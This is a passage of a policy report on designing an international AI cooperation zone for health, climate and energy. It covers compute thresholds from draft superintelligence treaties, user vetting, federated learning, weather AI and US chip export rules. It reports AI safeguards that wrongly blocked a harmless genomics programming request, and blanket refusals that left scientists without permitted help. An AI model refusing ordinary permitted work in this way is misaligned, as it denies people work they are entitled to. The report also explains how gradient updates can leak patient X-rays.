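Under a capability test, approval depends on what the model could do, whatever the applicants intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, uses compute as a proxy for capability. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The lower limit is 8,000 times the tuberculosis project's 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Chinese general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds the upper limit.

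A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same two limits and sets out an approval process for training runs between them. Before such a run started, the government responsible would send all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP to a new international agency, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. The agency could also request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

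Compute limits alone would not stay effective. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, so after a little more than four years (log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2), a developer could train a model as capable as today's largest permitted ones with less compute than the lower limit, and without telling anyone. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

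This is why the draft also limits research. Those limits extend to work that would make violations harder to detect. In the monitored range, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Anthropic has already done something similar on a small scale. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and at first did not tell users when the limit applied. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and that it later apologised and made the restriction visible. A zone could limit the general-purpose tools it provides in the same way, preferably telling users from the start.

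Specialised AI would keep a good deal of freedom under both drafts. The agreement is meant to let developers keep creating safe models for narrow tasks, with explicit exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Under the companion treaty, a fifteen-member council could exempt medical technology that the agency's director considered safe, by a two-thirds vote (ten votes if everyone were present). Such an exemption could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or presume approval for runs between the limits.

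A health zone might need that vote sooner than one would expect from its X-ray model. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and would have needed no permission. But ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Evo 2, a genome model from 2025, took about twice that. This puts two specialised models at or over a limit meant to stop superintelligence.

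Compute thresholds can also fail in the other direction, because they measure only the size of a training run. A small model of a dangerous virus would pass without review, while a large, harmless weather model would need approval. A health zone that copied the draft's thresholds would guard against the wrong danger, since the draft is meant to address superintelligence rather than viruses.

Examiners could instead test the finished model on dangerous tasks. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes tests that range from help with laboratory problems to writing code for laboratory machines, and finds a clear rise in scores across generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors because their makers added safeguards that block risky tasks. An examiner who left those safeguards on would partly be measuring the safeguards. The test also comes after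 training, when somebody already has the model.

### Identity of the user

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names at the same price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Any paying customer can use Fable. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for risky material. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications automatically pass a flagged request to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 on a set of scientific research tasks, and that the gap comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened. Most scientists would therefore lose little by using Fable, though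 a virologist might lose nearly all of the model's usefulness.

The company decides who gets the fuller version. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security teams. Applicants using OpenAI's form for biologists, for example, must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and show that the research fits their institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person to oversee access. An approved organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend its access at any time without a refund.

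A zone could vet whole institutions in much the same way. A chart of possible biosecurity requirements from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) includes regular training on dual-use research, an internal body that enforces safety rules, and a plan to reduce the risks of any work on especially dangerous pathogens. These checks are sensible, but they assess the institution rather than the individual scientist. They could admit a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory and exclude a careful scientist whose poor university has no biosafety office. In the tuberculosis project, the smallest country would probably have the most trouble meeting the requirements.

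Safeguards also block some harmless requests from people without approval. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking it to help rewrite a widely used genomics program in another programming language. The safeguards rejected the request immediately, although the task was software engineering. In August Anthropic cut safeguard interventions on biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

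Restricting access to an AI capability protects less when people can get it elsewhere. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Four models whose parameters anyone can download answered, and a molecular biologist gave two of them 85 per cent, compared with 75 for the older Claude Opus 5. One question doesn't prove much, and this one may have been harmless. Still, if users can download a capability elsewhere, vetting them before they use it in a zone would mostly add paperwork.

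Identity can also mean nationality, which would be awkward in a project involving five countries. The US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos on 12 June, three days after Fable's release. According to Patro, Anthropic could no longer serve the models to anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own employees, and withdrew them because it could not check everyone's citizenship. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on 1 July. In over 99 per cent of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the controls. Mythos 5 was at first restored only for a set of American organisations.

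A zone that relied on either model would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, however carefully its admissions office had vetted the scientists. In effect, the supplier and its government would also have been deciding which work could take place in the zone.

### Four projects, four tests

Suppose four teams apply on the same day. A hospital wants to train a model that finds tumours in scans. A vaccine institute wants to predict how a virus will evolve. A power company is building a controller to balance an electricity grid that has a lot of wind and solar power. A climate institute wants a general-purpose model to read papers, write simulation code and analyse results. The verdicts below are inferences from the rules already described.

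| Project | Stated purpose | Field | Capability | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit the hospital |
| Pathogen evolution | Admit | Admit | Compute limit may miss it; a direct test should flag it | Admit only with biosafety vetting |
| Grid controller | Admit | Admit | Admit on compute | Admit the grid operator |
| General-purpose model for climate science | Admit | Admit | Refuse to train a new one above 10²⁴ FLOP; limits do not cover use of an existing one | Admit the institute |

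All four projects pass the tests of purpose and field, because their aims are respectable and their subjects appear in Article 59's list. The two tests would still exclude an openly military project, but they cannot distinguish among applicants who know the rules and describe their work to fit them.

The tumour model is the easy case, and it would benefit most from rules like Article 59, because developing it mainly requires patients' scans. Its training run would probably be tiny by the draft agreement's standards. The risk comes afterwards, for example if an insurer ran the model on old scans to find customers to reject. None of the four tests can prevent that at entry, so the hospital would have to accept limits on later use as a condition of admission.

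The tests give conflicting results for the pathogen model. Forecasts of a virus's evolution help scientists choose the right vaccine before a variant spreads, but someone who wanted to evade a vaccine might want the same forecasts. The model has an excellent purpose, belongs to the field of public health, and may be small enough to fall below every compute limit, so three plausible rules would admit the most dangerous of the four projects without further review. Testing the model directly should reveal the danger, and vetting would then determine who may work on it and who may see the results. The zone might also publish the forecasts that vaccine makers need and keep the model private.

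The grid controller's dangers lie mostly outside the model. A mistake could black out a city, so testing the controller matters more than deciding whether to admit it, and the AI Act accordingly treats safety components of electricity supply as high-risk. The training data are also sensitive, because a detailed map of a country's grid and its weak points would help an attacker, and some partners in the zone may be the governments the data's owner worries about. None of the four tests covers this risk, so the owner would need its own right to refuse access to the data.

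The climate institute's application depends on whether it wants to train a new general-purpose model or use an existing one, which its title doesn't specify. Training a new one would quickly reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit should apply because the model could do far more than climate science. If the institute only wants to use an existing model, the training limits don't apply. Vetting can then confirm that the institute employs real climate scientists, but not what they will ask the model.

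### Whether a "health only" rule can hold

The climate case has an equivalent in medicine. A health-only rule depends on separating work by subject, which general-purpose models have made harder. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks, making them run about four times faster on average. The work benefited biology but relied on programming skill, which the model could apply just as well to missile software. Patro's program had the opposite problem, because a programming task looked like biology.

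The same company had earlier used Claude to design proteins by running specialised tools that other scientists had published. It allowed up to 10,000 dollars of computing for each target, which buys about 2,500 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip that performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is at most about 9 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the draft agreement's lower limit. The limit would not have applied anyway, because it covers training, not the use of finished models. A field rule would have approved the work as medicine. Nothing suggests that approval would have been wrong here, but the rule would also have automatically approved work on a harmful target.

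The rule works best if the zone develops only specialised models. A program that turns an X-ray into a score can't be prompted to write malware, and anyone can see what it produces. It would remain a health model even if people misused the score.

If the zone rents access to a general-purpose model, the rule has to apply to each request. Suppose the zone's scientists send a million requests a year, of which 20 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 20 at most are real. At ten minutes each, checking them takes some 1,700 hours, about one full-time job. The zone could afford to hire someone for this, but that person would have to be an expert in several sciences, stay alert through roughly 500 false alarms for every real one, and recognise a harmful request that its sender had disguised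 as ordinary research.

The rule fails if the zone trains its own general-purpose model. Developers could leave some material out of the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but that removes only some knowledge of one danger. A model that can read papers, write code and plan experiments for doctors can do the same for other people, even if it was funded as a health model.

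The most defensible version is therefore quite narrow. The zone could use the field list to decide which projects receive money and patients' data, while riskier biology would also require a direct test of the model and vetted users. The zone would release only specialised models, but its staff would probably still want general-purpose assistants for their daily work, and a zone that banned them would fall behind laboratories that allowed them. The tuberculosis team would face that choice in its first week, when it had to write the code that loads the X-rays.

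## Pooling data, computing power and models

The reasons to build a cooperation zone differ by field. Medicine sometimes needs data from more patients, or more varied ones, than one country has. Weather forecasting needs observations from the whole planet, which governments already exchange. In energy, the need for pooling is narrower and is clearest in fusion research. Faster training is a poor reason to build a zone for the tuberculosis model, because one country can train it on a single chip in an afternoon.

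### Training a model across hospitals

The medical case for pooling is strongest for rare diseases. Doctors now divide even common cancers, such as lung cancer, into genetic subtypes, so "all cancers are becoming rare cancers", according to *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. Few hospitals see enough patients with any one subtype to learn much from them. Variety in the data also matters because models tend to lose accuracy in hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, as *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* explains.

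Privacy law often prevents hospitals from pooling their patient records in one place. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without moving the records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the copy's parameters to a coordinating server. In the standard version, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described in 2017, the server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result back for another round of training.

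For each parameter, the server computes w = Σ(n_k/n) · w_k, where w_k is the parameter's value after hospital k has trained its copy, n_k is the number of patients at that hospital, n is the total number of patients, and Σ is the sum over all hospitals. If three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and training leaves one parameter at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, the new shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.65. An unweighted average would be 0.5. The server does the same for millions of other parameters, and all three hospitals start the next round from the new shared values.

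The method needs little bandwidth. An image model with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, so over a hundred rounds each hospital would send 10 gigabytes and receive the same amount. Sending a million X-rays of 10 megabytes each would mean transferring 10 terabytes. A hospital with a mediocre internet connection could therefore take part if it had a suitable computer and someone to maintain it.

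### What federations have achieved

The best-known international test concerned glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline the tumour on brain scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The University of Pennsylvania led the federation. According to *OpenFL*, the federation also gave the sites a graphical program so that clinicians could use the models themselves. The federation's model was 33 per cent better than a model trained only on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that a surgeon would target, and 23 per cent better at outlining the whole tumour.

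The public model was trained on only a few hundred patients, so the comparison mostly measures the value of adding thousands more. It doesn't show that averaging works better than copying the scans to one place, or that the data had to come from six continents. American doctors diagnose more than 10,000 glioblastomas a year, so the United States could in principle have collected 6,314 cases on its own. A country of five million people has about 150 new cases a year and would need more than 40 years to collect that many.

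*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* compared centralised training with federated training, which leaves the data in place, using records of 46,570 people in 27 countries. Its main measure was the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used only local data averaged 0.75, the centralised model reached 0.76 and the federated one 0.79. On simple accuracy, the centralised model scored 85 per cent and the federated one 84. Federated training therefore performed about as well as centralised training, but only modestly better than training on local data alone.

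*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* describes the existing project closest to the imaginary tuberculosis one. The project trained models on records from six HIV clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico to predict, among other things, which patients would die within one or three years and which would develop tuberculosis within a year. On all four tasks, federated training performed nearly as well as training on pooled records. The clinics belong to a research consortium and needed no treaty or shared list of prohibitions.

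A large country may not need foreign partners to pool data. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used data on 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, joining the federation improved a small neural network by 0.06 on average, but a simpler statistical model by only 0.002. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. By the same logic, the smallest members of a zone would gain the most from its data, and members with large archives would need another reason to join.

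### Leaks and uneven data

Even when records stay in the hospital, the updates can reveal them. Suppose the first layer of a model multiplies each pixel of an X-ray by a weight and then adds a constant. When the hospital trains on a single image, the correction to a pixel's weight equals the correction to the constant times the pixel's brightness. If the server receives corrections of 1.4 for the weight and 2 for the constant, dividing the first by the second gives the pixel's brightness, 0.7. Repeating this for every pixel recovers the X-ray.

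Hospitals normally train on many images before sending an update, which combines the corrections from all of them. But *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct recognisable images from updates averaged over several images or training steps.

One defence is to hide the individual updates. Two hospitals agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update is then unreadable on its own, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together. In *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, hospitals in Taipei, Hsinchu and Yunlin sent encrypted updates, which a central server combined. But the coordinator can no longer examine any single hospital's contribution, so it may not notice when one of them has mislabelled its scans or is sabotaging the model.

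A second defence, differential privacy, adds enough random noise during training to hide the effect of any one patient. More noise gives more privacy but less accuracy. The loss of accuracy is usually worst when there are few patients to average over, as with rare diseases and small countries, which have the most to gain from pooling.

Uneven data cause a different problem. In the example above, the hospital with 6,000 patients had 60 per cent of the weight in the average and the smallest hospital had 10 per cent. If the smallest hospital got 0.2 because its patients really are different, the shared value of 0.65 may serve them badly. The HIV researchers found that the benefits varied with each clinic's size and how much its patients differed from those at other clinics. They recommend local fine-tuning, in which a clinic trains the finished shared model a little more on its own patients'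 data.

Hospitals also have to define their terms the same way. Before a model is trained, somebody has to decide whether "tuberculosis" in the records means a laboratory result or a doctor's opinion. The stroke registries in *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* first agreed on a common set of data definitions, and their federated analysis then reproduced the centralised results exactly. Agreeing on definitions is slow, tedious work, and a permanent institution might do it better than a series of projects funded by short research grants.

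### A trial that needed no zone

Sweden has produced some of the best evidence for AI in medicine without any international institution. In January 2026 The Lancet published the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

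Gommers and colleagues reported that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although that difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had already shown that radiologists had to do 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

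Sweden had a breast screening programme, women taking part in it and cancer records, and it could buy the software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint had trained its product on mammograms from several countries, so the work depended on international data, but the company got the data through ordinary contracts. Breast screening is a large market in rich countries, which gives companies a reason to collect the data themselves.

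Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, and several companies sell it. The five countries in the tuberculosis project would first have to explain why they don't just buy a licence. They could have reasonable grounds, though each supports a much narrower case than "AI for tuberculosis". They might want a model for children, whom the recommendation leaves out, or one that works better for people with HIV, whose X-rays often look different. They might also think they could produce the software more cheaply together.

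Language is another gap that companies have been slow to fill. AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A UN scientific panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find the failures. Health ministries in countries that share a language could split the cost of recording consultations, writing test questions and paying nurses to mark the answers, without any hospital having to send private records abroad.

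### Weather and climate

Governments pooled weather data long before AI. A storm that reaches Portugal on Friday may be over the Atlantic on Monday, so no weather service can forecast a week ahead from observations of its own territory alone. Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, share observations through a common telecommunications system. A policy they adopted in 2021 requires each member to exchange a core set of data without charge or restriction. The standards for the basic network call for surface stations at least every 200 kilometres that report hourly, and sites every 500 kilometres that launch weather balloons twice a day.

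Many poor countries fall well short of those standards. Stations need spare parts, balloons cost money every day, and forecasters in other countries may benefit most from a new station. A UN-backed fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, therefore helps pay for running the stations as well as building them. It is one of the better models for a zone because it treats a poor country's data as a contribution that others should pay for.

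The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, turns these observations into forecasts. It has also used them to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. That reconstruction, ERA5, made AI forecasting possible. Developers give a model the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state six hours later, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. The trained model forecasts ten days ahead by making forty of these predictions in a row, using each as the starting point for the next.

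ECMWF put its first AI model into daily operation in February 2025. In the Centre's own evaluation, the model outperformed the conventional physics-based model by up to 20 per cent on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Its grid was coarser, at roughly 30 kilometres compared with 9, which makes it less useful for local details such as mountain winds. The Centre runs the two models side by side.

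Google DeepMind had already used the same data to build GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023. It beat the Centre's best conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its developers owned no weather stations, but once the jointly produced dataset was public, a single company could build the model.

Poorer countries have already used these models. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach them, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined ECMWF's AI model, a Google model called NeuralGCM and historical rainfall records. Fiona Burlig and colleagues had earlier tested conventional monsoon forecasts in a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, and found that farmers changed how much land they planted and how much they spent on it.

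A government no longer needs a supercomputer to produce a weather forecast, since a trained model can run on one good chip. But the model still has to start from today's weather, so its forecasts will be worse where there are few observations. Longer-term climate projections are harder than forecasts because they concern temperatures outside the historical record.

Governments exchange weather observations through the WMO without having to give up any use of AI, and armies use the same observations as farmers. Adding such a condition could make everyone's forecasts worse, because a country that lost access might stop sending its own observations. A climate zone would do better to leave the existing exchange alone and attach its conditions to something new, such as money for weather stations or computing time.

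### Energy, saved and spent

*Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions* (Fornabaio, Saloum et al., 2026) mentions several possible uses of AI in energy, including forecasting demand, maintaining equipment before it fails and speeding up battery research. Most of this work belongs to individual grid operators, who have their own data and good security reasons not to share it. Fusion is different because the people running the next large machine will need to learn from the failures of earlier machines in other countries.

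A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a gas hot enough for fusion. Sometimes the magnets lose control of the gas within thousandths of a second. Physicists call this a disruption, and it can damage the machine. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, will be so large that its operators can't risk hundreds of disruptions to collect training examples.

Julian Kates-Harbeck, Alexey Svyatkovskiy and William Tang tested a way round this in a 2019 paper in *Nature*. They trained a neural network on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in California, and used it to predict disruptions at JET, a larger European machine in England. An alarm counted only if it came at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption, about the time operators need to react. The network gave useful warnings for JET without training on its data, and adding a small amount of JET data improved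 them. The test used archived experiments, so it doesn't show how the system would perform in live operation. It is still good evidence for sharing data, because ITER needs this kind of transfer between machines.

Controlling a single machine takes less cooperation and can be done by one company and one laboratory. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss university reported that their AI, trained first in a simulator, had controlled a real tokamak in Lausanne by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

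AI also uses a lot of electricity. Data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that this will rise to 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and expects AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 TWh. Fornabaio and colleagues argue that AI will help to cut emissions only if governments and companies manage this demand carefully. Nature and People Foundation's *AI and Environment* (2026) also warns of a rebound, in which AI makes something more efficient, its price falls and people use more of it.

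A zone for specialised models would add very little to the total. If it had 1,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, running them all year would take about 12 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.012 TWh. Training the tuberculosis model once takes about 5 kilowatt-hours. Barbados uses roughly 1 TWh a year, so even there the pool would add little more than 1 per cent to demand. A hundred times as many chips, the scale of a frontier laboratory, would use more electricity than Barbados does now, so a zone that trained its own general-purpose model would have to consider electricity supply when choosing its host country.

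### Sharing computing time

AI computing power is located in roughly 30 countries, mainly the United States and China, according to a speaker in the Internet Governance Forum's session record *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). Several governments want to build shared pools. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, reports a plan for African countries to combine their machines so that researchers can take on projects too large for any one country. The regional pools proposed at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados would aim only for a basic level of access, and governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund them. Xinhua's coverage of the Bridgetown proposal included no rule for dividing up computing time.

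European governments already have a rule for sharing LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. A joint body of the European Union owns half of it, and a group of countries owns the other half. The joint body gives its share of computing time to researchers in many countries, mostly through competitions judged by scientific reviewers. The group divides its share among its members according to how much each has paid.

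A zone could use the same two principles, but dividing computing time in proportion to payment gives poor members almost nothing, and competitions favour universities that are good at writing proposals. Splitting part of the time equally as well would guarantee the basic level that the Bridgetown participants wanted. The pool of 1,000 chips would provide about 7 million chip-hours a year if the machines did useful work 80 per cent of the time. If the five members divided half of this by payment and a quarter equally, and awarded the last quarter by competition, a member that paid 2 per cent of the cost would get 1 per cent of the total for its payment and 5 per cent from the equal share. That would be 420,000 chip-hours, before any it won by competition.

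This is plenty for specialised work. The tuberculosis run takes about 3.5 chip-hours even at a tenth of an H100 chip's top speed, so a hundred attempts at it would use less than a thousandth of the smallest member's share. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes some 700,000 chip-hours on H100s running at a typical 40 per cent of their top speed, which is a tenth of all members' combined time for a year. Allocation would be difficult when one team wanted a run of that size and dozens of small teams had to wait for it. The zone would need a rule on how much of the pool one project may take. It would also need a rule that passes unused time on to other members, because a country with few engineers may otherwise hold hundreds of thousands of hours that nobody uses.

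The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that Europe and other "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, could together gather enough computing power to train frontier models within a few years. They would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up after that. The blueprint also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. Its plan is to compete in general-purpose AI, which the admission rules of a health and climate zone would mostly exclude.

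Members can pool models, or the skills to make them, instead of machines. In October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a single model for particle physics. It would learn from billions of simulated collisions and replace parts of a long chain of specialised programs. CERN would contribute physicists, data and experience of large-scale computing, and Mistral its expertise in training large models. A zone for medicine could make a similar agreement with a company, but it would have to settle in advance who would own the model.

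### The American chip rule

Most of the best AI chips are American designs, so the US government has a say in who may use a shared pool of computing power. For years its controls covered only the chips themselves. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency for export controls, decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A foreign company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed much of that gap. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop people using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

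Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The list has also long included Haiti, one of the five countries in the HIV study.

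"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 of these chips. A Chinese or Haitian partner in the tuberculosis project would need only a tiny fraction of that.

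The rule could still cause problems for a larger zone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count as one if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. If five national laboratories formed such a network, their chips would be counted together. Letting a Chinese company take a turn using the whole pool of 1,000 H100s could then put the network over the threshold, even though each laboratory alone would have stayed below it. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a zone that bought its chips for other members and later admitted a Chinese company might then need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

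The rule's effect on universities and public hospitals is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the restricted customers as "companies", while Wiley uses the broader word "entity". The difference would determine whether a state hospital in Shanghai is restricted, and the zone's lawyers would want an answer before anyone was given access. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemptions include recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, but mentions none for medical or climate research.

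The rule also affects where members could locate a pool. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the US government considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. Indonesia would be a natural host for the project's machines because it has one of the largest numbers of tuberculosis patients in the world. Chips for a data centre there owned by the five governments would need a licence, but chips for one owned by an American cloud company might not. Renting from the American company would be quicker but would leave the members dependent on a foreign supplier for access to their own pool.

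Federated learning avoids part of the problem, because each hospital trains on its own machine and may need only one or two chips. Finished models are also easier to move than chips. The new rule formally scraps an American control on the parameters of some advanced models, a control the government had already said it would not enforce. A member that could not use the zone's computers might still receive the tuberculosis model and run it on an ordinary machine at home, but its scientists would have had a smaller part in making it.

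## Legal protection, membership, voting and funding

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, so five countries could not exempt their zone from the American chip rule without American consent. They could protect it from each other, and especially from the host country. Legal protection might mean that the host's officials may not interfere with the zone's premises and archives, that its scientists can come and go, that its work continues despite sanctions, or that its members have ruled out military research. Existing institutions have tried all four, with mixed success.

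### Premises, archives and people

CERN has unusually strong legal protection. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives it legal personality in its members' territories, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The Convention leaves immunities to separate agreements. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in 1965, as it expanded across the border. The *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) refers to both agreements and gives CERN similar protection in other member states that accept it.

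*The International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland) Order 2009* (2009) makes CERN's archives and premises as inviolable as an embassy's, although CERN has no laboratory in Scotland. Officials may enter the premises only if the Director-General or an authorised representative expressly agrees.

The same immunity could reassure a health ministry nervous about sending X-rays to a foreign campus, because the host's police could not lawfully copy them. It would not stop hackers or a government willing to break the agreement. It would also complicate privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation treats sending personal data to an international organisation like sending them outside the Union, even if the organisation is in Paris. A Spanish hospital would therefore need one of the regulation's approved arrangements before sending X-rays to the zone. Patients whose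 records leaked might be unable to sue in a local court, so the founders would have to offer them arbitration or agree to waive immunity.

CERN's rules on movement are weaker. Members must "facilitate" the exchange of scientists and technical information, but each keeps its own immigration law and may withhold anything it considers sensitive for its security. Movement therefore depends more on the host's attitude than on the treaty.

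SESAME, a laboratory north-west of Amman in Jordan, opened in 2017. Its machine sends electrons round a ring at nearly the speed of light, and researchers use the intense light the electrons give off to study proteins, materials and ancient manuscripts. The members include Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus. The founders had to take this into account when they chose a site, and Jordan was the only founder that had diplomatic relations with all the others.

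SESAME's founders modelled it on CERN and had UNESCO's support, but a laboratory's legal status cannot protect its scientists at home. In 2010 bombers in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, two Iranian physicists with links to SESAME, and Iran blamed Israel. Shared membership also did not stop Iran and Israel from going to war in June 2025. The laboratory shows that people from hostile countries can work in one building even if their governments have not reconciled, and a tuberculosis project would need no more than that.

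### Sanctions

SESAME also had funding problems. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to give it 5 million dollars on top of their ordinary contributions, but banking sanctions kept Iran from transferring its share for years. SESAME's statutes could not solve this because they did not bind the governments and banks that enforced the sanctions.

The nearest thing to a general exemption from sanctions is Resolution 2664, which the UN Security Council adopted in December 2022. It lets aid organisations supply money and goods to meet basic human needs without breaching the Council's asset freezes. Screening patients for tuberculosis might qualify, but a shared data centre for AI research probably wouldn't. National sanctions and export controls still apply unless governments add matching exemptions to their own laws, as some have.

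A zone with a sanctioned member would therefore have to negotiate before it opened. Its founders could ask each government that imposes sanctions for a standing licence covering a named project, a list of equipment and a bank account. This is an inference, as no published plan for a zone includes such a licence. A licence is easier to revoke than a treaty, and a government could threaten to revoke it to influence the zone's work.

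### Military work and the Antarctic Treaty

Under the CERN Convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Publication makes the military exclusion easier to trust, because a laboratory that publishes everything has little to offer a secret weapons programme. A health zone could adopt the publication rule only in part, since it would have to withhold patients' records and perhaps some models of pathogens.

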